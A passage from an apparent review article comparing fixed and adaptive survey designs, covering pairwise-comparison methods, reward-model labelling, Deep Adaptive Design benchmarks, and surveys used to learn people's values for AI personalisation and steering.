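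Their method, ALEC, ranks the alternatives again after every answer. It then asks the respondent to compare the current leader with the highest-ranked alternative they haven't yet compared it with. Once they have compared the leader with every other alternative, ALEC moves on to the second-ranked one.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that comparing the leader and a rival directly reduces the error variance of the estimated difference between them more than any other single question does. Suppose a chain of three earlier comparisons links the two. The estimated difference then has three times the error variance of a single answer, and one direct comparison reduces this to 0.75 times the variance of a single answer. The proof doesn't show which difference is worth estimating more precisely, so they describe ALEC as a heuristic.

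All methods started from the same $n$ random comparisons and then chose $n$ more. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs in which each method found the truly best alternative at the middle of three noise levels ($\sigma=0.3$).

| Method | Use of the answers | 7 alternatives | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | none | 74.9 | 66.3 | 61.4 |
| A-optimal design | none | 77.1 | 69.0 | 60.6 |
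| Frozen order | first $n$ only | 79.8 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Harker's original rule | after every answer | 77.6 | 68.7 | 61.9 |
| ALEC | after every answer | 79.5 | 74.3 | 68.2 |
| All pairs | – | 80.8 | 76.6 | 76.1 |

The *A-optimal* design picks pairs that reduce the average error of all the estimated priorities, without using any answers. The *frozen* order ranks the alternatives once, after the first $n$ answers, and then follows ALEC's order without updating it, so it is in effect a two-round survey.

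With 15 alternatives, ALEC beats random pairs by 6.8 percentage points but the frozen order by only 1.7, so most of the gain comes from looking at the answers once. At this noise level, the difference between ALEC and the frozen order isn't statistically significant for any number of alternatives. At the highest noise level ($\sigma=0.5$), the difference with 15 alternatives is 6.1 points and statistically significant. In that setting, ALEC finds the best alternative in 56.0% of runs, compared with 43.8% for random pairs.

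No row shows the best possible fixed design for this goal. Even the A-optimal design is slightly worse than random pairs in the last column. It is the natural candidate because there is no basis for favouring some alternatives before any answers are in, but it is meant for a different goal, estimating every priority well.

Harker's rule, from 1987, also chooses each question based on earlier answers, but it does only about as well as random pairs when there are 15 alternatives. Like the A-optimal design, it aims to estimate the whole set of priorities. Part of its disadvantage comes from its estimation method, but ALEC still finds the best alternative more often with 11 or 15 alternatives when both use the same method. A variant that corrects an arbitrary feature of Harker's rule reaches 70.7%, higher than ALEC.

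Updating the ranking after every answer helps most when there are many alternatives and few questions. With 15 alternatives, it adds 4.2 points after eight further comparisons, averaged over the three noise levels (95% interval 2.8 to 5.7). With seven alternatives, the difference is negligible. After 30 further comparisons, the advantage shrinks to 1.1 points at the lowest noise level but is still 5.1 points at the highest. The benefit disappeared in another test with 11 alternatives, where the priorities came from a distribution that more often produces one clear winner.

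Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also let the survey stop early. After each answer, they calculate an upper bound on the probability that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best alternative, and they stop when this bound falls to 10%, or after $2n$ further comparisons. With 11 or 15 alternatives, this saves between 11% and 36% of the maximum $2n$ further comparisons. Compared with asking a fixed number of ALEC questions that is at least as large as the stopping rule's average, the rule is significantly more accurate in only one of six scenarios and never significantly less accurate. It is most useful for deciding how long the survey should be, since that depends on how noisy the answers are, which nobody knows beforehand.

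### Reward models

The same choice arises in training language models. A *reward model* is a scoring function that developers fit to human comparisons of a language model's responses and then use to train the language model. In a simple version, the score is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and people choose between responses according to the logistic model. The developers have a large pool of response pairs and can pay for labels on only some of them.

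Much of the benefit of choosing pairs well doesn't require any labels. Suppose 99 in 100 pairs differ only in length and the rest only in accuracy. Measure variance in units of what a single label leaves. Random sampling of $k$ pairs then gives a total variance for the two weights of

$$\frac{1}{0.99k}+\frac{1}{0.01k}\approx\frac{101}{k},$$

while dividing the labels equally between the two kinds gives $\frac2k+\frac2k=\frac4k$. The designed list needs only a twenty-fifth as many labels for the same precision, and the developers can write it before anyone has labelled anything. An active method that beat random sampling by a factor of 25 in this pool might have learned nothing from the labels.

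An adaptive policy's advantage over the best fixed design is limited if the scores don't differ too much. If no pair in the pool has a score difference above 2, every label carries between 0.105 and 0.25 units of information. The developers can choose in advance the pairs that would be best if every label carried the same amount, as in the ratings model. In large samples, this fixed design needs at most $0.25/0.105\approx2.4$ times as many labels as any adaptive policy with the same precision. If the differences go up to 4, the factor is about 14, because an adaptive policy can avoid the many pairs whose outcome is obvious.

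A second batch should recover most of even that factor. In a survey of residents, each person has their own weights, so the questioner has to start again with everyone. A reward model of this kind has a single set of weights for all labellers, so a modest first batch shows roughly which pairs are close, and the developers can use that to choose the second batch. They need to wait for labels only once, and any number of people can work on each batch in parallel.

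These limits assume that the features stay the same. If training the reward model also changes the features, the developers can't tell in advance which pairs will be informative, and the factor of 2.4 no longer holds. The limits also concern how precisely the weights are estimated. If the developers only want to identify the best response to each prompt, comparisons between two poor responses add little, and the developers need labels to find out which responses are poor.

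## How large is the gap in measured preference surveys?

The factor of 2.4 for reward models came from a formula. For a particular survey, researchers can instead use a computer to search for a good fixed list of questions and a good adaptive policy, then test both on the same simulated respondents. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) did this for a survey of choices between money now and money later, and found that the adaptive policy yielded about twice as much information as the fixed list.

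### Twenty questions about waiting for money

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call *temporal discounting*. Every question in the survey has the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?", and the questioner chooses both $R$ and $D$. A simulated respondent values the delayed £100 at

$$V=\frac{100}{1+kD},$$

where $k$ is that respondent's discount rate. At the median rate of 0.014, £100 in 30 days is worth £70 today, and £100 in 70 days is worth £50. The respondent chooses to wait with probability

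$$0.01+0.98\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{V-R}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The parameter $\alpha$, in pounds, describes how much the respondent wavers when the two options are close. The constants mean that even an obvious choice goes the wrong way one time in a hundred.

The questioner wants to learn both $k$ and $\alpha$. In the prior, $\log k$ is normal with a mean of −4.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and $\alpha$ is usually below £4. Respondents therefore differ from one another far more than any one of them wavers. For about two thirds of them, the sum today that equals £100 in 30 days lies between £34 and £91. But if someone's sum is £70 and $\alpha$ is £2, they say "yes" to an offer of £76 today about 99% of the time. Each respondent's answer is in doubt only within a band of a few pounds, and the questioner doesn't know beforehand where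 that band is.

### How to estimate the information

Let $\theta$ stand for a respondent's $k$ and $\alpha$, and $h$ for the 20 questions and answers. The expected information gain is the average of

$$\log p(h\mid\theta)-\log p(h).$$

The first term is easy to calculate from the model. The second is the probability of the same answers from a respondent drawn at random from the prior, and it has no simple formula. Foster and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw a respondent $\theta_0$ and simulate the answers $h$, then draw $L$ other respondents and work out how likely each of them would have been to give those answers. The estimate is

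$$\log p(h\mid\theta_0)-\log\left(\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}p(h\mid\theta_\ell)\right).$$

The average tends to be too high because it includes the respondent who actually gave the answers. The estimate is therefore, on average, a lower bound on the information, and it can never exceed $\log(L+1)$. Leaving that respondent out of the average gives an upper bound, and the two bounds converge as $L$ grows. With $L=5{,}000$, they differ by at most about 0.1 for every method in the discounting survey.

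The logarithms are natural ones, so the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. The lower bounds for 20 questions are:

| Questionnaire | How it chooses questions | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Kirby's set | fixed, written by hand | 1.86 |
| Optimised list | fixed, chosen by computer for this prior | 2.52 |
| Frye's rule | adaptive rule made for this type of question | 3.50 |
| Badapted | adaptive, recalculates after every answer | 4.45 |
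| Deep Adaptive Design | adaptive, learned in advance | 5.02 |

The learned policy gains 2.0 times as much information as the optimised list and 2.7 times as much as Kirby's. Only the first ratio estimates the adaptivity gap, because the second also includes the gain from using a better fixed list. That gain accounts for about a fifth of the difference between Kirby's list and the learned policy.

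A fixed list probably can't gain much more than 2.52 nats. If respondents never wavered or slipped, each question would only reveal whether $k$ was above the threshold $(100/R-1)/D$. Then 20 fixed questions could gain at most $\log 21\approx3.04$ nats, as with the bus pass prices. Real answers also carry some information about $\alpha$, so this is a rough guide, not a strict limit.

A difference of 2.5 nats means that the optimised list typically leaves a range of plausible values for $k$ and $\alpha$ about $e^{2.5}\approx12$ times as large as the range the learned policy leaves. In this survey, the information from a fixed list grows roughly with the logarithm of its length, so the list would need very roughly 12 times as many questions, or about 240, to match the policy.

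### A policy that plans ahead

Badapted estimates the posterior after every answer and searches for the question with the largest expected gain. This took 25 seconds for 20 questions on an ordinary processor. The learned policy took less than a tenth of a second, because it does its calculations before the survey begins. It is a neural network that takes the questions and answers so far and returns the next $R$ and $D$. Training repeatedly runs the whole questionnaire on simulated respondents and adjusts the network to raise the lower bound on the total information. The designer therefore doesn't have to store a tree with a million nodes or run a long calculation while the respondent waits.

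The learned policy also gained more information than Badapted. Foster and colleagues suggest two reasons. Badapted has to approximate the posterior, and a poor approximation leads to poor questions. It also considers only the next question, whereas the learned policy is trained on complete questionnaires, which rewards questions that make later ones more useful.

They illustrate the second reason with the task of cutting a line from 0 to 1 into three pieces as equal as possible. A person who plans one cut at a time cuts at ½ and then at ¼ or ¾, although cuts at ⅓ and ⅔ would make the pieces equal. The same thing happens in a small test of locating one signal source on a line with two measurements. The greedy policy measures in the middle first. The learned policy starts left of the middle, then concentrates on the larger stretch to the right, and gains more from the two measurements together.

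### Two later tests of the same survey

Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026), in *TESTBED*, repeated the discounting experiment with new software. They trained each adaptive policy for 12 hours and used a billion comparison respondents for the estimates, so the lower and upper bounds are almost identical. The optimised fixed list gained 2.57 nats and the best adaptive policy gained 4.81, a ratio of 1.87. The fixed list's gain is very close to the 2021 figure, although a different program found the list.

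In *Step-DAD*, Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure for adaptive questionnaires. Their method runs a learned policy for ten questions, fits the posterior to the respondent's answers, and retrains the policy for the remaining ten. They estimate that it gains 6.71 nats, which would make the ratio 2.7.

That number is doubtful, even though Hedman and colleagues chose an estimator meant to err on the low side. It comes from only 16 simulated histories, compared with 2,048 for the policies without retraining. It also looks too high for 20 questions of this kind. If the questioner already knew a respondent's $k$ and $\alpha$ and could put every question where it would be most informative, the usual large-sample approximation would give about 5.6 nats on average. A real questioner has to use some questions to find those places. If 5.6 is roughly the ceiling for any policy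 and 2.57 is close to the best fixed list, the gap for this survey is between about 1.9 and 2.2.

### Why some problems have almost no gap

Foster and colleagues ran the same comparison on an epidemic. The experimenter picks four times at which to count infections and wants to learn the infection rate. The optimised fixed times gained 2.02 nats and the learned adaptive policy gained 2.11, so adapting added only 4%. In a third problem, the experimenter takes 30 measurements to locate two hidden signal sources on a plane. Fixed measurements gained 8.84 nats and adaptive ones gained 10.93, or 24% more.

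Kerrigan and colleagues cover eight problems, including two preference surveys. The table gives their lower bounds in nats, and its "adaptive" column shows the result for the best of several trained policies.

| Problem | Random | Fixed, optimised | Adaptive, best | Adaptive ÷ random | Adaptive ÷ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money now or later | 2.06 | 2.57 | 4.81 | 2.33 | 1.87 |
| Choice between baskets of goods | 9.70 | 11.25 | 15.77 | 1.63 | 1.40 |
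| Locating two sources | 8.30 | 8.87 | 18.56 | 2.24 | 2.09 |
| Drug level in blood | 3.37 | 4.05 | 4.08 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Speed of an enzyme | 4.98 | 5.98 | 6.01 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Pole on a cart | 4.73 | 7.15 | 7.19 | 1.52 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | 2.34 | 3.98 | 3.96 | 1.69 | 0.99 |
| Double pendulum | 8.47 | 12.31 | 12.05 | 1.42 | 0.98 |

In the last five rows, adapting gains practically nothing over the optimised list. Comparing the adaptive policies only with random questions would have shown gains of 21% to 69% on the same five problems.

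Much of the spread comes from differences in how uncertain the experimenter is at the start. The prior gives each mass and length to within about 10% in the pendulum and cart problems, and each parameter to within about 25% in the drug problem, so a design that suits the average case suits nearly every case. In the discounting survey, one standard deviation changes $k$ by a factor of 4.5, and the questioner learns almost nothing by asking one respondent the best question for another.

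But a wide prior alone does not create a gap. The two enzyme parameters can each lie anywhere between 20 and 200, and adapting still adds only half a percent. Each enzyme measurement is a number with a constant error, much like the ratings for which a fixed list loses nothing. A fixed list that covers the whole range of concentrations includes informative measurements for every enzyme. In the discounting survey and the search for hidden sources, by contrast, a badly placed question reveals little because its answer is almost certain or the signal is too weak.

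### Choosing between baskets of goods

In the second preference survey, each of ten questions shows a respondent two baskets with up to 100 units each of three goods. The respondent says how strongly they prefer one to the other by moving a slider between 0 and 1. A basket with quantities $x_1,x_2,x_3$ has the utility

$$U(x)=\left(w_1x_1^{\rho}+w_2x_2^{\rho}+w_3x_3^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $\rho$ describes how readily the respondent accepts one good in place of another. Economists call this the constant elasticity of substitution model. A basket with 50 units of every good has a utility of 50 for every respondent.

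The slider position depends on the difference in utility multiplied by the respondent's sensitivity. A difference of about 6 is enough to push the slider to its end for a respondent of median sensitivity, as is a difference of 0.3 for someone one standard deviation more sensitive. Once the slider is at the end, the answer shows only which basket the respondent prefers. Anywhere in between, it also shows the size of the difference, with an error of only about a quarter of a unit of utility for baskets that are 50 units apart.

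The questioner therefore needs baskets that are very different in content but almost equal in value to this respondent, and finding them requires some knowledge of the weights. A fixed list can keep the slider away from its ends by pairing nearly identical baskets. In the model this works for every respondent, but the answers give less information about the weights, because the error shrinks more slowly than the difference between the baskets. This may be why the optimised list does fairly well here and adapting adds 40% to the information instead of doubling it.

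The percentage depends on the measure. Kerrigan and colleagues also trained a second network to estimate the parameters from each completed questionnaire, and recorded its mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. For the baskets, the error was 0.53 with the fixed list and 0.053 with the best adaptive policy, a factor of ten. For the discounting survey, the errors were 0.61 and 0.16, a factor of nearly four.

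These factors probably overstate the gap for squared error, because the fixed list was optimised for information, whereas the policy with the smallest error in each survey was trained to reduce squared error. In the discounting survey, that policy gained 3.37 nats, compared with 4.81 for the most informative policy, but its error was about half as large.

The drug problem shows that the mismatch can be misleading. One adaptive policy had an error of 0.38, against 0.62 for the fixed list, although it gained less information than the list. These figures don't show whether adapting reduced the error or whether a fixed list chosen for squared error would have done just as well.

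### When the adaptive side is too weak

Estimates of the gap are too large when the fixed list is poor and too small when the adaptive policy is poor. In the search for two hidden sources, for example, the fixed result hardly changed between 2021 and 2026, but the adaptive result rose from 10.93 to 18.56 nats, which raised the estimated ratio of adaptive to fixed from 1.24 to 2.09.

Part of the increase comes from measurement. Foster and colleagues used 500,000 comparison samples for this problem, so their lower bound could not exceed 13.1 nats, and estimates near such a limit are too low. Their upper bound was 12.38 nats. Kerrigan and colleagues used a billion samples and estimated 12.05 nats for a policy of the same kind, which would have made the ratio 1.36. The rest of the increase came from better networks and training methods.

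Giving a network the question number made an unexpectedly large difference. The best policy usually depends on how many questions are left, but some networks receive only the earlier questions and answers and must infer that number from them. Kerrigan and colleagues trained one such network on the search for two sources, and it gained just 5.65 nats, less than random measurements. When they gave the same type of network the question number as an input, it gained 14.33. Comparing the first network with the fixed list would have suggested that adapting does harm, although on this problem it can more than double the information gained.

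The ratios of 0.99 and 0.98 for the pendulums have a similar explanation. The true gap can't be below 1, so training failed to find a policy as good as the fixed list. The gap in those two problems could be exactly 1, or slightly larger than anyone has yet found.

### Looking at the answers once

Hedman and colleagues also tested questionnaires with two rounds of five questions each. For the baskets of goods, these gained between 13.0 and 13.7 nats, compared with 9.3 to 11.2 for a single fixed list and 13.9 to 14.6 for their best adaptive policy. Adapting the questions once, between rounds, therefore provided about three quarters of that policy's advantage over the fixed list. If the 15.77 nats that Kerrigan and colleagues report is closer to the true optimum, the share is nearer to half. The two-round questionnaire also gained more than a fully adaptive policy that Hedman and colleagues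 had trained in advance, which gained only 10.2 to 11.5 nats because the ends of the slider scale make training difficult.

The result was very different for a single hidden source and ten measurements. The fixed list gained 3.95 nats, and choosing the last four measurements after seeing the first six raised this only to 3.97. The learned policy gained 7.04, or 7.76 with retraining after the sixth measurement. Choosing the last four together may have helped so little because a measurement has to be close to the source to be useful, and a searcher gets there in small steps. The computer may also have failed to find the best last four, since such a batch is hard to optimise.

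The gain from a second look also depends on its timing. Hedman and colleagues retrained their policies at different points in the discounting survey and in the search for one source, and in both the gain was largest around the middle or shortly after it. Before then, there are too few answers to learn much about the respondent, and later too few questions remain to improve.

### From simulated respondents to people

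The respondents in all these experiments follow exactly the model that the policies were trained on, with parameters drawn from the same prior, but real people may not. Hedman and colleagues tested a similar mismatch in the search for a hidden source by placing the sources where the training prior gave them low probability. As they moved the sources further away, the information gained by the policy trained in advance fell almost to zero, while the policy with retraining kept gaining information because retraining used the measurements already taken. A survey of real people could go wrong in the same way if the designers misjudged how patient the population is. An optimised fixed list also relies on the prior, so it would do worse too, and the ratio could move in either direction.

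With people, researchers can't calculate the information gained, because nobody knows a respondent's true $k$. They have to judge a questionnaire by something they can observe, such as how well it predicts later choices. The result still depends on what they compare the adaptive survey with. For the discounting survey, the simulations allow a direct comparison of the three usual baselines:

| Baseline | Information (nats) | Apparent gain from the learned policy |
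|---|---|---|
| Conventional: Kirby's set | 1.86 | 2.7 times |
| Random questions | 2.25 | 2.2 times |
| Optimised fixed list | 2.52 | 2.0 times |

The figure for random questions comes from Hedman and colleagues, and the others come from Foster and colleagues. Random questions beat the set that Kirby, a psychologist, wrote with care. They had the advantage of coming from a distribution chosen with the model in mind, while Kirby didn't write his set for this prior.

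However, "random" questions can differ greatly between studies. For the baskets of goods, they gained 2.49 nats in the tests by Hedman and colleagues but 9.70 in those by Kerrigan and colleagues, although the optimised lists in the two studies scored about the same. The best adaptive policies would look about six times as good as the first random baseline but less than twice as good as the second.

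To measure the gap in people, a trial therefore needs a group that answers an optimised fixed list. The researchers should build that list from the same pilot data as the adaptive policy, give it the same number of questions, and optimise it for the outcome they intend to measure. They should also analyse both groups' answers with the same statistical model. With a third group that answers the conventional questionnaire, they could measure how much of the improvement comes from better questions alone.

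## Can a fixed survey suffice for an AI system to learn people's values?

Developers who want an AI system to learn people's values may have one of three goals, and a fixed survey can be good enough for one but not another.

Whether a fixed survey suffices depends on its purpose. If the goal is to predict one person's answers to new questions, it suffices when its predictions are nearly as accurate as those from the same number of adaptively chosen questions. If the goal is to estimate how views are distributed in a population, it suffices when it gets the shares about right with an affordable number of respondents, even if it reveals little about any one of them. If the goal is to steer an AI system's behaviour for a particular person, the answers have to indicate what that person wants in situations the survey didn't mention, and the system has to act on them.

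Researchers often don't say what they mean by values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of papers on aligning AI systems, found that 79% of them neither defined nor described "values", although 90% treated values as measurable.

### Eight questions out of 131

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, a long questionnaire on topics such as religion, politics and immigration. Their data came from 5,652 respondents in the United States and the United Kingdom, who had each answered about 130 questions. The researchers turned nearly every question into a choice between two statements, for example that religion is or isn't important in the respondent's life.

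Their system uses a neural network, trained on 3,956 of these people, to convert any set of answers into a posterior over 32 numbers that summarise a person's values. It then estimates how much each unasked question would reveal about the answers it has to predict, and asks the one with the highest estimate. It stops when the highest remaining estimate is below a set fraction of the first question's estimate.

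Xu and colleagues tested the system on 848 other respondents, with a pool of 131 questions and eight answers to predict for each person. The table shows what share of the full questionnaire's gain in accuracy the system achieved with fewer questions.

| Questions asked | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 70.1% |
| 8.1 on average (own stopping rule) | 93.5% |
| All | 100% |

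Asking everyone ten questions instead of stopping early raised accuracy by another 0.32 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this a fixed budget, but the system still chose the ten questions adaptively. The comparison therefore shows that stopping early saves about two questions per person, but it doesn't test a fixed list of questions.

Their other baselines don't fill this gap. A standard computerised adaptive test recovered at most 42% of the improvement, but it places everyone on a single scale, which poorly suits a survey about both religion and economics. Three others also choose questions adaptively, with help from a language model, and the last asks no questions and predicts the most common answer.

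Some of the results still apply to fixed lists. The system has no information about the respondent before the first answer, so a fixed list could open with the same question and recover the same 43.5%. If that question has two possible answers, at most two different questions can come next. A fixed list of all three questions would therefore recover about 70% or more, as long as the extra answer doesn't make the predictions worse. The same argument gives no useful limit for eight questions, because a tree with eight levels can hold 255 questions, more than the 131 in the pool. A fixed list could need anywhere from about eight questions to most of the pool to do as well as the system does with eight.

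The percentages also make small differences in accuracy look large. The system's lead over the best version of the standard adaptive test (93.5% against 42.2%) is 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, so the full questionnaire must improve accuracy by only about three points in this test.

A short list isn't always enough, either. Xu and colleagues also used PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and general beliefs about the world. The system stopped after about eight of 33 questions with only 62.5% of the improvement. The single-scale test reached 58.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

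### Adaptive questions against random ones

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptive questions with random ones. Its system, CAPE, asks a new user five questions about how they want an AI assistant to explain something, such as whether they want formal definitions or humour. It chooses what to ask about from 15 criteria, of which a typical user cares about two to four.

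CAPE learns which preferences go together from other users' complete profiles, then uses this to predict a user's preferences on the criteria it doesn't ask about. A language model writes a response to suit the predicted profile, and another copy of the model judges how well the response fits the user's true profile. On the resulting scale, 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response written with full knowledge of the user. The users are simulated, 50 for each of 100 problems in each of four fields.

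| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Most of CAPE's score is available without asking anything. Its five questions add between four and six points to what the population average achieves.

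Adaptive choice accounts for a small part of that. In a separate test, five adaptive questions closed 24% of the remaining gap to full knowledge. Five random questions closed 21%, or seven eighths as much, and six random questions did as well as five adaptive ones. A well-chosen fixed list should do at least as well as a random one, so CAPE's advantage over the best list is probably even smaller. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations between preferences, the score stayed close to the population average however many questions they asked. For these users, inferring the unasked preferences well matters much more than which questions are asked.

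CAPE adapts its questions to a user's answers, even though its model is a linear regression with Gaussian errors and a fixed list loses nothing in the linear ratings model. The difference is that a user's answers are inputs to CAPE's regression, so they affect how uncertain its predictions are. When two users gave different answers to a question, CAPE's next question differed between 39% and 62% of the time.

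A system can adapt often without learning much. CollabLLM, a language model trained for general conversation, changed its questions more often than CAPE in mathematics (44% against 39%) but scored only 26. The reinforcement learning policy asked every user the same questions in mathematics and scored 76.2. However, this policy also predicted the profile differently from CAPE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a fixed list.

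Simulated users answer more consistently than people do. Bose and colleagues say that they didn't test noisy or changing preferences.

### One question per resident

Estimating a population's views is easier in one respect, because the questioner can make up for short questionnaires by asking more people. Suppose the town wants to know what share of residents would pay more than each of the 15 prices for a bus pass, but doesn't need to know any individual's limit. It asks each of 12,000 residents about one price, chosen at random. About 800 people answer for each price, so the standard error of each share is at most 1.8 percentage points.

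An adaptive survey would still use the answers more efficiently. With 12,000 answers, binary search could find the exact price band of 3,000 residents. Each share would then be estimated from all 3,000, and the standard error would fall to 0.9 points. That is 3.75 times as many people per share as the fixed survey's 800, the same ratio as 15 fixed questions to four adaptive ones for a single resident. So averaging over people doesn't remove the gap, but the town can compensate by recruiting more residents. That doesn't work for finding one resident's limit, because nobody else can answer for that person.

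If the questions are unrelated, adapting gains much less. Suppose the town has 40 yes/no questions. Residents are evenly split on half of them, and only 5% say "yes" to each of the others. The town gets the lowest total variance if the number of answers it collects for each question is proportional to that question's standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the answers evenly among the questions requires about 15% more of them for the same total variance, and a small pilot would avoid most of that excess.

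Short fixed questionnaires are less useful for finding out which views people tend to hold together. If 2,000 residents each answer five of the 40 questions, chosen at random, about 250 people answer each question, but only about 26 answer both questions in any given pair. Averaging also does not remove errors that respondents share, such as those caused by a misleading question.

### Surveys that respondents help to write

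In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) describe a method that relies heavily on pooling. Respondents see two ideas at a time, choose the better one, and continue for as long as they like. They can also add their own ideas, which later respondents see once the organisers approve them.

New York City used the method in 2010 and 2011 to collect ideas for its sustainability plan. The survey started with 25 ideas and ended with 269, which form 36,046 possible pairs. The 1,436 respondents gave 31,893 responses, an average of 22 each. There were fewer responses than pairs, but each idea appeared in about 237 comparisons on average. A statistical model estimated how much each respondent valued every idea, using other people's answers where a respondent gave few. An idea's score is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent prefers it to another randomly chosen idea.

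This survey, which Salganik and Levy call adaptive, is only partly adaptive in the sense used for adaptivity gaps. The website is more likely to show pairs that have received few votes, whichever idea won, so the choice of pairs doesn't depend on how people voted. Later questions depend on what people think only when someone adds an idea.

### Choosing whom to ask

A questioner can also adapt by choosing respondents. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Whom to Query for What* with three existing surveys, including a large American election survey. In each round, a language model selects one question for the whole group. A second neural network sorts people by their demographic characteristics and any earlier answers, and the system asks a varied selection of them the question. The network then fills in everyone else's answers. Ding and colleagues trained the system on respondents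 in the South and tested it in the West, with 20 questions to choose from and five to predict.

When the system could ask 10% of the people in each round of the election survey, its accuracy was 17.1% higher than the strongest baseline's after one round and 12.6% higher after four. The system had no answers to adapt to in the first round, so its largest advantage came from choosing respondents by their characteristics and filling in missing answers, and a fixed survey can do both. In further tests, filling in answers helped substantially more than choosing informative questions instead of random ones, although the benefit of informative questions grew over the rounds.

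These figures measure how well the system predicts individuals, averaged over the group. A survey can predict individuals badly and still estimate the population's views well. If 52% of residents prefer the library to the museum, a prediction of a randomly chosen resident's preference based only on a perfect estimate of that share will be right just 52% of the time.

Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, estimate population shares directly, but only in simulation. They want to know how popular each of seven alternatives is. A question offers some of the alternatives and asks which one the respondent would choose, so there are 120 possible questions. Longer lists can be more informative but also take more effort to answer, so people may skip them. After 100 questions, the squared errors were:

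| How the questions were chosen | Squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| Highest information gain | 0.0152 |
| Information gain times chance of a response, full search | 0.0119 |
| The same, with a faster partial search | 0.0117 |

In Fukuda and Inoue's study, adapting the questions without accounting for skipped ones did worse than choosing questions at random. The best adaptive method reduced the error by about 10%, and some of that reduction may come from learning how long a list people will tolerate. A pilot could find that length before a fixed survey begins. The study didn't test an optimised fixed list.

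### From answers to behaviour

Good predictions of a person's answers don't guarantee that an AI system will act on them. Xu and colleagues tried to steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, by calculating a vector from a person's survey answers and adding it to the model's internal activations. They then tested whether the model made the same choices as that person on new questions.

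With all of a person's available answers from the World Values Survey, the steered model matched 64.9% of their other answers, compared with 63.3% when it used an average respondent's profile. Personal information therefore added 1.6 percentage points. The same information added 6.2 points for the network that predicts answers directly, without the language model. So about three quarters of the gain was lost in getting the language model to express the predicted views.

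No subset of the survey's questions can provide more information than all the answers together. If all the answers add only 1.6 points, choosing questions adaptively can't help much until steering improves. A newer or larger model might make better use of the answers.

People also don't always act on the values they report. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that general moral values predict everyday behaviour less well than values tied to a specific context. In a related test, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trains language models on 594 descriptions of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. It then checks their answers to new survey questions and whether the training also changes their behaviour in concrete situations. A model could pass the survey test and fail the behavioural one, and more questions of the same kind might only improve its survey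 answers.

Researchers can also test steering by asking the people concerned. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants rated AI responses to five scenarios for how much each was "like me", without knowing how the AI had produced it. One response drew on the participant's earlier conversations with a chatbot, and another on their answers to a 57-item questionnaire. The other two came from a persona with opposite values and a random persona. This design compares a fixed questionnaire with open conversation for the purpose that matters to a user. It can't isolate the effect of adaptive questions, since a casual conversation differs from a questionnaire in many other ways.

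### What everyone's answers to the same questions make possible

The adaptive systems of 2026 depend on data from fixed surveys. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on the answers of people who had each answered about 130 questions, and CAPE learned from complete profiles. From such data, a system can learn, for example, how views on religion relate to views on immigration. If every respondent had answered only the eight questions that were most informative about them, then for many pairs of questions few people would have answered both, and the next system would have had much less to learn from.

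Researchers can also reuse a fixed survey for purposes its designers never considered. The network that Xu and colleagues trained on the World Values Survey worked on PrimeX without retraining, although PrimeX has different respondents and questions. Eight answers chosen to predict one set of opinions might be of little use for predicting another.

A fixed survey is also easier to audit. Anyone can read the questions, count the answers, and repeat the survey later to see whether views have changed. To check an adaptive survey, an auditor also needs the exact model that chose the questions. But using a fixed survey doesn't ensure good records or up-to-date values. Among the papers reviewed in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 77% of those that used human raters didn't state how many they used, and 53% of the full set treated values as static.

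Xu and colleagues point to evidence that respondents take less care as a survey goes on, so the last of 130 comparable answers may be less reliable than the eighth.

### Views that the list leaves out

Systems that infer most of a person's views from other people's answers are least reliable for people with unusual views. In the World Values Survey test, 27% of the answers differed from the most common answer to the question. The steered language model predicted only 40.7% of these correctly, even when given all of the person's available answers.

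Ding and colleagues similarly found that raising the share of people asked in each round from 10% to 50% increased overall accuracy after four rounds only from 48.8% to 50.7%. For the 5% of people whose predictions benefit most from their own answers, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 56.1%. This difference is partly due to how they selected that group, but it also shows that an average can hide the people for whom a short survey works badly.

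Other views are missing because nobody thought to ask about them. Salganik and Levy describe an experiment on what people value in a job. When respondents were asked to choose from five answers, nearly all of them did. When they could answer in their own words, nearly 60% gave an answer that wasn't among the five. In the New York survey, respondents wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas, such as connecting ships to the electricity grid so that they don't run their engines in port. Respondents also wrote seven of the top ten in a similar survey on education by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Salganik and Levy attribute this to the number and variety of the new ideas, since these scored lower on average than the original ones.

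People's preferences also vary with context. Bose and colleagues note that the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics but intuitive explanations in biology. A questionnaire completed only once would have to ask about every subject separately.

These are good reasons to add questions, but not necessarily to adapt them. Both versions of the question in the job experiment were fixed in advance, and the open-ended version captured the missing views. A fixed survey can end with "What have we left out?", and its organisers can put the best suggestions in the next edition.

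### When an interviewer writes new questions

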